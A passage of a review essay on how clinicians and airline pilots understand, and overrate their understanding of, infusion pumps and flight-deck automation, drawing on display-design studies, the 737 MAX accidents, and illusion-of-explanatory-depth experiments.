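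A display like that needs a sensor that can measure the flow, and the drop counter could not measure it during free flow. Newer pumps use clamps and other mechanisms to prevent free flow, and some sound an alarm if the mechanism is not engaged. In an article in the trade magazine TechNation, Juuso Leinonen of the patient safety organisation ECRI explains that this alarm reports only the state of the mechanism. The pump still can't detect whether medication is flowing through the tube. If it wrongly registers the mechanism as engaged, free flow may begin without an alarm.

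*Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event* (2006) describes free flow through a smart pump after someone had loaded the tubing incorrectly. Smart pumps contain a library of drugs with dose limits, some of which are only warnings, and sound an alarm if the user enters a dose outside those limits. This protects against a mistyped dose, but the limits don't apply to a drug that flows past the pump's mechanism. The manufacturer later changed the pump's messages and the part that held the tubing.

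The opposite error is also possible. *Infusion pump flow rate deviation* (Hult et al., 2024) reports that a pump with an elongated infusion set could deliver considerably less than programmed. The display showed more than the patient had received, and no alarm sounded. A nurse with a clear display and a perfect understanding of how the pump was supposed to work would still be wrong about the dose. Making the software's record more visible would not correct the mistake, because the record is wrong.

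### Redesigned controls and screens

Yue, Woods and Cook worked on a redesign of the drip controller at Ohio State University in 1992. Woods and colleagues draw on this work to explain why physicians left the clip wheel open, and suggest remedies for each cause. Physicians who don't know about the step need a better manual or training. Those who know about it but forget need a reminder, such as a checklist. Feedback about the state of the controller would let both groups discover the mistake before they needed the drug. The designer could also use a forcing function, which stops the user from continuing until a step is complete. For example, a slot could be too narrow to accept the clip while its wheel is open.

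Of these remedies, feedback might teach physicians how the clip affects the flow, whereas a slot that only accepts a closed clip would prevent the mistake even if they never learned why it mattered. Woods and colleagues caution that any of the remedies would still have to be worked out in detail. In discussing the clip, they diagnose the problem but don't test a display by comparing people using the old and new designs.

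A redesign of a patient-controlled analgesia pump, published in 1998, did go through such a test. These pumps let patients give themselves a dose of painkiller by pressing a button, within limits that a nurse has programmed. The researchers started with a commercial model, the Abbott Lifecare 4100 PCA Plus II. After bench tests and field observations, they designed an interface with fewer programming steps, clearer labels and messages, and an easier way to correct errors. It also gave users better feedback on their commands and an overview of where they were in the programming sequence.

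Twelve student nurses each carried out six programming tasks with a computer prototype of the new interface and six with a simulation of the old one. They were faster with the new one, made fewer errors and rated their mental workload as lower. The result for errors is the weakest of the three because it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which disregards the possibility that the new interface could be worse. If that possibility is included, the reported chi-squared value of 3.33 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

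The test also can't show which change produced the measured benefits. The overview showed users their position in the sequence, which had been hidden. But the new interface also had fewer steps, and that alone could explain all the benefits, because a shorter sequence offers fewer opportunities for error even if users understand it no better.

Syroid, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Graphical user interface simplifies infusion pump programming*, came closer to the problem in the nitroprusside incident because they tested whether users could detect errors as well as program the pump. They began with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways a task can go wrong and the consequences of each. They then designed a syringe pump interface that showed the pump's operating state in more than one place at once. Anaesthesia residents used it in a laboratory and in simulated clinical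 settings. Syroid and colleagues concluded that it simplified programming and improved the detection of pump faults.

Showing a pump's state in several places helps when users miss information because they are looking elsewhere, but not when the information is wrong or ambiguous. A second screen showing the nitroprusside controller's messages would have given staff another reason to believe that no drug was flowing. To find out whether a display helps with that kind of fault, researchers have to include cases in which the pump's sensors give misleading readings.

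Another design is meant to make it easier to keep track of several pumps. *Improved usability of a multi-infusion setup using a centralized control interface* describes a screen that gives each pump a row showing the drug's name, concentration and rate. When a pump sounds an alarm, a red overlay on its row shows the message. Intensive care nurses thought aloud as they reviewed successive versions, and the screen was revised until neither they nor the designers wanted further changes.

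Nurses who tried the screen completed a set of tasks with an average of 40 clicks and one error, compared with 73 clicks and three errors on the separate pumps. They took about seven minutes with either interface, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The nurses already knew the separate pumps and had not used the new screen, so familiarity should have favoured the pumps. They also preferred the new screen.

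A display with a row for each pump might have made it easier to notice which infusions were running during the heart operation. As with the analgesia pump, the evidence is about performance. To test whether the nurses had gained a better mental model, the researchers would have needed to ask them to predict a pump's behavior, such as what it would do after someone changed a syringe during an alarm.

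### What clinicians know about the pumps they use

Staff may not learn an infusion pump's rules simply by using it, so experience may not make up for a poor display. In *Lost in menuspace*, Nunnally, Nemeth and colleagues (2004) studied experienced professionals programming infusion pumps in a large city teaching hospital. Their early findings indicated that people with more programming experience were no more proficient. The researchers suggest that complicated menus prevented users from forming an adequate mental model, so they lost their place.

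In *Mishaps Involving IV Infusion Pumps Concern Reader*, Meyer (1993), an anaesthesiologist who had used one brand of pump since 1987, listed the mistakes he had made with it and marked those that seemed to become rarer with practice. One was mounting a syringe too high, so that the pump didn't grip it and the syringe slid when it should have delivered the drug. A user can see the syringe slide and learn from it, whereas a wrong turn in a menu may leave no trace. This could explain why practice seemed to help Meyer with the syringe but didn't help with programming in the study by Nunnally and colleagues, though one physician's recollections can't establish how often anyone made either kind of mistake.

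More recent interviews show that some knowledge gaps persist because users can work around them. In *How external and internal resources influence user action*, Iacovides, Blandford and colleagues (2016) asked hospital staff about the pumps they used. The pumps had a blue button for connecting to an additional programming station, which the hospital did not need. Participants did not know what the button was for, and one replied, "That's a good question. I've never used it".

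That participant did not know what the button was for, but did not overrate their understanding of it, at least once asked. Not knowing was also harmless in that hospital. A screen during set-up was more relevant to the work. After loading the tubing and closing the door, the user had to confirm "SpaceLine", the name of the standard type of tubing. Several participants could explain the term, but others were unsure what they were confirming. The name on the screen could help users choose the right tubing only if they knew what it meant. Some departments used another type. Oncology staff, for example, needed tubing that would not react with chemotherapy drugs.

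Like the heart-surgery monitor, a new pump can be difficult even for staff who have no misconceptions about it. Williams, Walgos and Karpala (2026), in *Usability of the Baxter Novum Syringe Pump in Rapid Turnover Procedural Areas*, report that their institution introduced a new syringe pump in June 2024. Anaesthesia staff in areas where they treat patients in quick succession had used smart pumps in about three-quarters of cases. Smart-pump use fell after the new model arrived and took four to five months to recover.

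In a survey, staff complained that the pump took too many steps to program and that they had to start again when they changed syringe size. Some practitioners avoided the pump altogether. Williams and colleagues published an AI-generated summary of the comments, which does not include how many people made each complaint. Other clinicians in the same health system had less trouble, and compliance with the pump's dose-checking software was over 90%. Williams and colleagues point out that changing syringe size is common in short procedures but would not come up when a nurse gives antibiotics on a ward.

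Baxter replied that it had tested the pump in a series of human factors studies that included anaesthesiologists, and that it expected to learn more from use in hospitals. The disagreement is about how well the design suits a particular kind of work. Staff who disliked re-entering the settings seem to have understood that part of the pump well. They later went back to using the pump, which Williams and colleagues attribute to adaptation, but this does not show that they had learned more about how it worked.

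Usability ratings may not even predict how well people perform with a pump. In *Infusion pump comparison during perioperative cardiac surgery simulation*, 24 trainees and experienced professionals used different pumps in a simulated heart operation. The anaesthesia professionals rated a pneumatic pump as more usable, but neither the time to complete each drug task correctly nor the participants' ratings of their workload differed significantly between pumps.

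Of the pump studies, *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring overrated understanding. Nurses finished every operating task within three minutes and every knowledge task within two, but their accuracy on some of the knowledge tasks was less than ideal. The researchers recorded 79 difficult operations, 9 near misses and 36 failures. The nurses nevertheless found the pump easy to use and rated programming errors as unlikely.

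The figures suggest overconfidence but don't establish it. The nurses rated how likely programming errors were, not how well they understood the pump. A nurse could also consider errors unlikely in everyday use and still fail an unusual task in a test. The 36 failures are a total for the whole group, so they don't show whether the nurses who made the most errors also thought errors least likely.

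These pump studies report errors, times, workload, preferences and opinions of the pump, but none reports how confident users were in their own understanding. To measure this in the test with knowledge tasks, researchers would only need to ask for a percentage confidence in each answer. They could then compare overconfidence between nurses using an ordinary pump and nurses using one that showed more of its state.

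## Airline pilots and the flight management system

Cooper wanted hospitals to confirm that clinicians could use a new device before using it on patients. Airlines already had similar checks. At one airline, pilots finishing their Boeing 737-300 training had to show in a four-hour simulator check that they could operate the aircraft's automation. Yet Sarter and Woods (1993) found in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that pilots with hundreds of hours on such aircraft did not know how parts of the automation behaved, and some were surprised to discover these gaps in their knowledge.

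### Why modes change without a command

A flight management system is a group of linked computers, controls and displays that can fly an airliner along a planned route with little help from the pilots. On the 737-300, pilots use a keyboard unit with a small screen to enter the route and the altitudes and speeds they want at each stage. When air traffic controllers ask for a quick change, pilots can turn a knob on a separate panel to set a new target, such as a heading, and press a button to select the mode that will follow it. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active.

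Modes also change when nobody selects a new one. For example, when the aircraft reaches the altitude the pilot set, the system switches from a climbing mode to one that holds the altitude. The system also changes modes to keep the airspeed safe. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot has chosen, but if that rate is so high that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches to another mode. The rate of climb may then change sharply although nobody has touched the controls.

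The same command can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. On that aircraft, selecting a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target put the system into a mode called open descent, which set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits in the programmed route. The pilot had apparently not realised the aircraft was so close to the earlier target. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

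On another airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, 289 rules governed the changes between vertical modes, and the pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them, according to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005).

Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. They attribute failures of mode awareness to faulty mental models and to displays that make the automation's state hard to work out. They began by asking 887 pilots of the 737-300 to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied.

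In one incident, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not update the cruising altitude in the keyboard unit, and the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots worked out the problem and began the descent, the aircraft dropped at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

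### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods used these reports to design a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that would expose gaps in pilots' knowledge. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, and each flight took about 60 minutes. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours on aircraft with this kind of automation. The other six were finishing their training and had none. An instructor sat in the other seat and acted as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did.

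Some of the test events happened in the simulator, while others were questions about what the pilot would do or expect. The researchers asked most of the questions during quiet parts of the flight, so pilots had the controls and displays in front of them, unlike the physicians in the humidifier interviews.

Most pilots handled routine tasks well. Fewer than six had any difficulty with jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

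The aborted take-off was much harder. Just before take-off, the researchers asked how the pilot would abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the engine power levers. Below 64 knots, it drives them to take-off power, and if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, it pushes them forward again. At 64 knots and above, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot aborting at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to take-off power while the aircraft is braking.

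Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, which would leave the autothrottle engaged. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised they had left out a step. Two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would do this in a real take-off if they did not expect the levers to move.

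They concluded that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle controls power during take-off. Another three had only inert knowledge of it, meaning that they remembered the relevant step only when prompted. The other four included the step at once, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

Pilots also had trouble predicting the mode display. During take-off, one abbreviation shows that the autothrottle is setting the power, and another shows that the pilot can now move the levers by hand. Five pilots expected both, 12 mentioned only one, and three predicted neither. Only one pilot could predict the full sequence of messages.

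In the next test, the researchers asked pilots how they would leave approach mode if controllers told them to turn and change altitude to avoid other traffic. In this mode, the automation follows two radio beams to the runway. The localizer gives the direction and the glideslope gives the angle of descent. Once the aircraft has captured both beams, the pilot cannot leave the mode by selecting another in the usual way. The pilot has to press the go-around buttons on the throttles, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors (which provide guidance bars on the display), or retune a radio.

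Three pilots knew all of these methods and three knew two of them. Seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, and seven knew no method that would work. Six pilots thought they could cancel approach mode by pressing its button again. This guess was reasonable but wrong, and a pilot trying to avoid a collision may not have time to discover the mistake.

Later, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

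In the study, 54% of pilots could describe the consequences of losing the signal, and 15% knew how these would differ below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disengage. Neither percentage gives a whole number of pilots out of 20, but they fit seven and two out of 13, so some pilots may not have answered.

Experience made a major difference on only three tasks. For example, all 14 experienced pilots could program a temporary descent to avoid traffic, while five of the six trainees could not. Pilots with a thousand hours had evidently learned a good deal, but experience made no such difference to their answers about the aborted take-off and approach mode.

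### How gaps stay hidden

After the flight, one pilot told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this," and added that the situation had never come to mind. Sarter and Woods took such remarks as a sign that pilots were poorly calibrated. They suggested three causes, which Woods and colleagues also give for operators in general.

Pilots may not notice gaps in their understanding of the automation because they rely on practised workarounds. In one task, pilots had to join a line running away from a radio beacon. The automatic route-following mode can only fly towards a point, so a pilot using it must first create a point somewhere on the line. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots preferred a simpler mode that follows the beacon's signal. This was sensible because it was quicker and let them keep their eyes off the keyboard at low altitude. But half of the experienced pilots had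 difficulty doing the task with the route-following mode, and they would have had no reason to discover this difficulty while using their usual method.

The second cause is that pilots rarely encounter situations that would reveal the gaps in their knowledge. For example, the gap in their knowledge of the autothrottle matters only if they abandon a take-off below 64 knots. Training does not necessarily fill such gaps. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), airline training managers say they teach some basic modes and that pilots "learn the rest of the system on the line", meaning on ordinary flights, where such situations seldom arise.

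The third cause is weak feedback. Woods and Sarter report that crews usually notice a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays of the automation's state. The pilot then knows that something is wrong but may not learn which rule caused it. A pilot who switches to a simpler mode and carries on keeps the same faulty mental model.

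The pilots' preference for the simpler beacon mode is good evidence that workarounds can hide gaps in understanding. The evidence for weak feedback is less direct because all 20 pilots used the same displays.

All three causes explain how a gap in understanding might last, but they do not fully explain why pilots would believe they had no gap. Pilots who never use a mode could say that they don't know it, and some did. The survey produced 14 reports about rarely used modes and features that pilots said they did not understand and did not consider critical. Pilots may be more likely to overrate their understanding of something they use every day, such as the autothrottle, because it works each time and seems familiar.

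### Testing the claim of overconfidence

Sarter and Woods based their claim on the pilots' remarks and on a comparison of the simulator results with earlier surveys. Their own survey had asked 737-300 pilots whether they agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed, 39% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Among the 37 pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, about two-thirds disagreed. Sarter and Woods judged that the problems in the simulator were more numerous and more serious than such answers suggested, particularly for the experienced pilots.

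A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If the 20 pilots in the simulator had answered the survey in the same proportions as the 135, about eight would have claimed to understand everything in the system. But only one of the 20 could predict all the mode messages during take-off, so at least seven of the eight would have overstated their understanding. The calculation counts a forgotten message as a failure to understand the system, which is a strict standard, and it assumes that the two groups were alike. Sarter and Woods did not compare each pilot's confidence with that pilot's performance.

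The simulator flight was also a deliberately hard test, because the researchers had built it from problems that pilots had reported. The survey question, however, was about the whole system, so a pilot who admitted to not understanding some modes might have meant one obscure feature or a dozen important ones. Nearly half the pilots admitted this, so overconfidence was far from universal.

The answers to individual questions suggest that pilots' awareness of the gaps in their knowledge varied by topic. Pilots had to say when the go-around mode, which helps them abandon a landing, becomes available. The answer is below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew the height, eight knew that it depended on height but could not remember the figure, four said they had no idea, and three gave a wrong answer. Most of those who did not know the answer were therefore aware of the gap. However, Sarter and Woods count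 14 pilots who suggested at least one way of leaving approach mode that would not have worked. Nobody asked these pilots how sure they were, so they may have been guessing.

Sarter and Woods describe the missing measurement elsewhere in the same report. They write that people's ratings of their own awareness are of little use alone, but could show how well calibrated people are if combined with other measures.

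Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe later came closer to doing this in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire describing events in which the automation had worked as designed but surprised the crew, and asked why each event had happened. They could use 178 of the replies. Most pilots rated their own knowledge of aircraft automation as "moderate" or "large", and fewer than 5% rated it as "small" or "very small".

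The pilots explained some events better than others. When the aircraft flew through the localizer beam after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. The reason was easy to see because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot in the same way. When the aircraft missed altitude restrictions during a programmed descent, only 21% gave explanations that were all acceptable. To understand why it missed them, pilots had to know about calculations that the system does not display.

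Neither rank nor flying experience was related to performance. Captains rated the flight management system as slightly more understandable than first officers did, with averages of 5.52 and 5.20, so they may have felt they understood it better even though they were no better at explaining it. But the difference is small, and the ratings covered how understandable the system was to pilots in general as well as to the person answering.

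However, pilots who thought the system was more predictable gave better explanations, so their impressions were not simply illusions. Mauro and colleagues do not report whether the pilots who claimed to know most about automation scored highest. They also put wrong explanations, admissions of ignorance and blank answers in one category. This is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it removes the distinction between being wrong and admitting ignorance, which matters most for calibration. Some pilots may also have struggled to explain an event because it did not apply to the aircraft they flew.

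These studies establish that many pilots had gaps in their knowledge and make it likely that some overrated their understanding. They do not show how common or how large the overrating was.

### Showing what the automation is trying to do

To make mode changes more visible, some Boeing displays briefly show a green box around the abbreviation for a mode that has just changed. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of these changes. In the same research, some pilots wrongly believed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. A brighter box might help pilots notice a change, but it would not correct that belief.

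Sarter and Woods suggested using sound or touch to signal mode changes, because pilots' eyes are already busy. They also proposed a display of the automation's recent and expected behaviour. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes a prototype, designed for a NASA simulator, that represented the modes as icons.

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested whether a new display improved pilots' predictions. The existing mode display on the MD-11 showed how the automation was controlling speed and altitude. Pilots had to work out for themselves what it was trying to achieve, and two quite different situations could produce almost the same message:

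| What the aircraft is doing | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Descending faster than usual because it started down late and has to get back to its planned path | PITCH, IDLE | LATE DESCENT |
| Holding its speed because the planned path is too steep, until the path becomes shallower | PITCH, IDLE | DESCENT OVERSPEED |

In both cases, the engines are idling and the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose. On the existing display, only the target speed beside these words differed. The new display named the aircraft's overall behaviour. A pilot who knew that the aircraft was in a late descent would have reason to expect a higher speed and to check whether the aircraft could still meet its next altitude restriction.

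Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group used the existing display with no extra training. A second group studied the vertical modes on a laptop the night before, most of them for an hour and a half to two hours, and then used the same display. The third group had the same training and used the new display. The researchers stopped the flight eight times and asked what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after a given change. Pilots also used sliding scales to construct the mode display they expected to see next.

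| Average score | Existing display | Training, existing display | Training, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructing the next mode display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Describing the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Describing the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |

Training alone did not produce a statistically significant improvement. The group with the new display did significantly better than both other groups at constructing the next mode display, and better than the untrained group at describing the current situation. Its pilots had less experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours compared with 1,672 in the untrained group.

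However, the test favoured the new display in two other ways. Its users had to choose one phrase, while the others had to choose two separate modes. The answer sheets also used the same names as the new display, so its users could answer partly by matching words, while the others had to translate. Feary and colleagues acknowledge both problems. These problems do not so easily explain the result for one question about the next situation, which asked where the aircraft's altitude target would come from. The group with the new display scored 96% on it, against 64% for the untrained group.

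This experiment is unusual among studies of cockpit displays because it includes some evidence about confidence. Pilots who used the new display said it made them more confident about what the automation was doing. They also predicted its behaviour better, so some of the extra confidence was probably justified. But Feary and colleagues did not measure confidence in the same units as accuracy, so it is unclear whether the display reduced overconfidence. On the construction task, the display group scored 12 percentage points above the untrained group. If the display had raised confidence by 20 points, its users would have understood the automation better but overrated their understanding by more than the untrained group did.

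The same researchers had surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots before the experiment. Fewer than a quarter thought their company's courses adequately covered how the automatic vertical mode worked. Pilots who ask for more training know they have something to learn, even if they can't say exactly what. An explanation would help them more than a warning against overconfidence.

Better displays have been slow to reach airliners. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021), Mumaw wrote that interfaces on the newest jets had changed little and that mode confusion still contributed to safety events. He blamed economics. If a new cockpit is too different from the old one, pilots may need a separate qualification to fly it, and a redesign also adds training costs and certification risk. Mumaw therefore proposed an extra screen that airlines could add to existing cockpits to show what the automation was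 doing and would do next. NASA's Langley Research Center tested a display with a similar purpose, called "Automation Does What?", in the simulator study *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (2020).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in Sarter and Woods's study used the autothrottle at every take-off and could have asked what it would do if they had to abort. The crew of the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 could not have asked about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, because nobody had told them it existed.

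*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains why the behaviour of MCAS would have been so confusing to pilots. An electric motor adjusts the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail that helps set the angle of the nose. If a faulty autopilot runs this motor in the nose-down direction, the pilot can stop it by pulling back on the control column, which operates a switch under the cockpit floor. Boeing designed MCAS to work while the pilot was pulling back, so MCAS disabled the switch. Pulling back therefore stopped the motor when a faulty autopilot was running it but not when MCAS was, and pilots could not tell which of the two was running it.

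During the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The captain did not understand what was wrong, but he kept the aircraft flying by using a thumb switch to correct its angle after each of 21 activations. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning these corrections. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Before the accident, a pilot who knew the older rule would probably have been sure that pulling back would stop the motor. On a prediction test that included MCAS, this answer would have been wrong and the pilot would have scored as overconfident. But the pilot would have had good reason to be confident, because the rule was correct for every system they had been told about, and practice with those systems could not have revealed the exception.

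The second accident, in Ethiopia in March 2019, does not fit this description as well. Hollnagel and Dekker treat both crews as unaware of the software, but Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had refreshed their training on how to disable it. Pilots can still know that a system exists and how to switch it off without being able to predict its behaviour. There is no record of how well the Ethiopian pilots thought they understood MCAS, so we can't tell whether they overrated their understanding.

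## Everyday devices, doctors and algorithms: experiments on why people feel they understand

Pilots and physicians rarely have to explain how their equipment works. Psychologists have asked students and online volunteers to explain objects, mostly household ones, and recorded how well they thought they understood each object before and after the attempt. These experiments measure the feeling of understanding, which the studies of operating rooms and cockpits mostly left out. Their weakness is that explaining a zipper to a researcher is very different from responding to an alarm during surgery.

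### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published twelve studies of the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski 2009) describes the basic procedure. Participants rated their understanding, then rated it again after giving each explanation, after answering the diagnostic question and after reading the expert's account. Each new rating was of what they had known at the start, so a lower one meant they now thought their first rating had been too high.

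Ratings fell sharply as the procedure went on, and participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Later experiments with shorter procedures found differences of 0.2 to 2.2 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the subject and the design.

Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge and found that people overestimated their knowledge of national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta much less than their knowledge of mechanisms. This contrast is the main reason for treating the illusion as more specific than general overconfidence. If the contrast holds for operators, they may accurately judge how well they can set up a humidifier, which is a procedure, but overestimate their understanding of why its alarm has sounded, which requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

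### Where the feeling comes from

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes. The most important for displays is that people mistake what they can work out while looking at a device for what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can see how the pedals drive the back wheel through the chain, so they may assume they could explain it from memory. Zemla and Corral cite a study by Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

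People may also confuse levels of explanation. A driver who learns what the brakes do for the car may feel they also understand the brake lines and pads, although each of those needs its own explanation. People also seldom explain devices to anyone, so they have few past failures to learn from. And they don't know in advance what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't easily test themselves. Knowledge of capital cities is easier to test, because a person either comes up with a name or doesn't.

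Keil later suggested that the feeling of understanding is useful because it signals when to stop looking for information. Nobody has time to study every device thoroughly, so a rough signal is better than none. But a signal that comes too early can cause problems for an operator.

Zemla and Corral tested their explanation, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, in a second experiment without photographs. They gave people true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or functions, without saying which answers were right. Those who had answered questions about mechanisms then rated their understanding of devices lower. But this confusion can't be the whole explanation, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates. The illusion seemed larger for devices, though the difference was only marginally significant.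 Rozenblit and Keil considered the confusion a small factor.

### Devices with visible parts

Rozenblit and Keil found a strong correlation between the ratio of a device's visible to hidden parts and people's first ratings of how well they understood it. The higher the ratio, the higher the ratings tended to be. They concluded that the illusion of understanding was most robust where people can see a mechanism and explain it on the spot. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if hidden mechanisms caused the illusion, since people would then be better calibrated about devices whose parts they can see. On this evidence, making a mechanism visible could lead people to overrate their understanding more.

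The correlation has another possible explanation. Zemla and Corral point out that devices with mostly visible parts tend to have fewer parts, while complicated ones such as televisions tend to hide them. People may have rated simple devices higher partly because they did understand them better. Zemla and Corral's experiment with photographs avoided this problem because both groups rated the same devices. Seeing the parts lowered the average rating for 40 of the 41 devices. The exception was a spray bottle, whose two ratings were almost the same.

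These findings may be compatible. A cyclist has seen the chain move hundreds of times, but a student looking at a photograph of a stapler in six pieces sees unfamiliar parts that aren't doing anything. People might feel they understand moving parts they know well, and realize they don't understand unfamiliar ones when they first see them. If so, a display could lower operators' confidence in the first week and raise it over the following year. None of these experiments tested this, and lower ratings don't show that the students learned anything from the photographs.

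Whether operators overrate their understanding also depends on whether the display will be there when they need it. A pilot who can read the mode from a screen has little need to remember it, so it seems harsh to call that pilot's confidence an illusion. The confidence becomes an illusion if the screen fails or the pilot has to plan without looking at it. Researchers could tell the two situations apart by giving people one prediction test with the display on and another with it off, and asking how confident they are each time.

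### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

Rozenblit and Keil's result is usually taken to mean that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in their knowledge of it. Meyers et al. tested this by having online volunteers rate six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. In their second and third experiments, a control group copied a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

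| Average fall in rating (scale of 1 to 7) | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | Control group, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: six devices (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | No control group |
| Experiment 2: the same devices (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3: devices, natural phenomena and economic issues (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After people explained one thing, their ratings of how well they understood other things fell at least as much as their rating for the thing they had explained. This happened even when the topics were unrelated. For example, people who explained how a zipper works then reported understanding less about how snow forms. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterward, but their understanding of everything else lower.

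The control group's ratings fell too, so part of the effect comes from being asked twice. People may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was exaggerated, or they may think harder the second time. In the second experiment, ratings of the explained device fell more than the control group's ratings (p = 0.046, one-tailed). A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold. The evidence that explaining lowers ratings of other things is considerably stronger.

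Meyers et al. offer two accounts of the effect. People might overestimate their knowledge of many separate things, and failing to explain one might make them doubt the rest. Or they might just be overconfident in general, with no special illusion about mechanisms, and any failed explanation might reduce that overconfidence. The contrast with facts and procedures counts against general overconfidence. But in unpublished work, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can presumably do, lowered ratings of unrelated things by a similar amount.

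The experiments are a limited challenge to Rozenblit and Keil. Meyers and his co-authors left out the training with the scale, the diagnostic question and the expert's account. They also asked people how well they understood each item now, not how well they had understood it at the start. The small falls in ratings therefore don't show that most of the original effect came from asking twice. More people also seem to have dropped out when they had to write an explanation, which could have left a more reflective group. Meyers and his co-authors reply that the effect was smaller in the third experiment, where the dropout was more uneven.

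Automation researchers who ask operators to rate their understanding before and after explaining a device need control groups to interpret the change. Suppose pilots rate their understanding of the autothrottle at 6, try to explain it, and then rate it at 5. A researcher could not conclude that they had overrated it by one point. To find out how much of the drop had to do with the autothrottle, the researcher would need a second group that explained something unrelated, such as a sewing machine, and a third that explained nothing.

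### Explaining as a remedy

Asking people to explain is also an easy way to make them less sure of themselves without telling them they are wrong. A hospital trainer could ask a nurse to describe what a pump will do if someone changes the syringe during an alarm, and wait for the nurse to get stuck.

Meyers et al. suspect that the resulting doubt is short-lived, though its duration is unknown, and they point out that it may not extend to things people think about only afterwards. The doubt can also spread to things people do understand. Someone who understands speedometers but rates that understanding lower after failing to explain a zipper has become worse calibrated. Operators need to lose confidence only where they are wrong, or they may hesitate over a correct action in an emergency.

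Failing to explain something doesn't by itself supply the missing knowledge. But explaining can help people learn when they have the material in front of them, and education researchers have often found it more effective than rereading. The trainer would therefore do well to follow the question with the answer, or let the nurse try it on a pump.

Other remedies act on people's first rating of their understanding. According to Zemla and Corral, Alter and colleagues found a smaller illusion when they asked people how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when they asked how the pen works. The Psychologist reports on a method in which people consider how well they could explain an object "in a step-by-step, causally connected manner", without writing the explanation. The instructions were less effective without that phrase. Meyers and his co-authors suspect that much of this method's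 effect comes from rating twice, though that would not easily explain why the wording mattered.

### Doctors, judges and algorithms

None of these experiments compared a hidden mechanism with a visible one while people kept using the device. Experiments on medical and legal decisions come closer to testing whether an obvious black box makes people overconfident, and their results are evidence against it.

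*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, then explained the steps and rated themselves again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Few patients can see into either process, yet participants felt they understood the doctor better, and that feeling weakened more after they tried to explain the steps.

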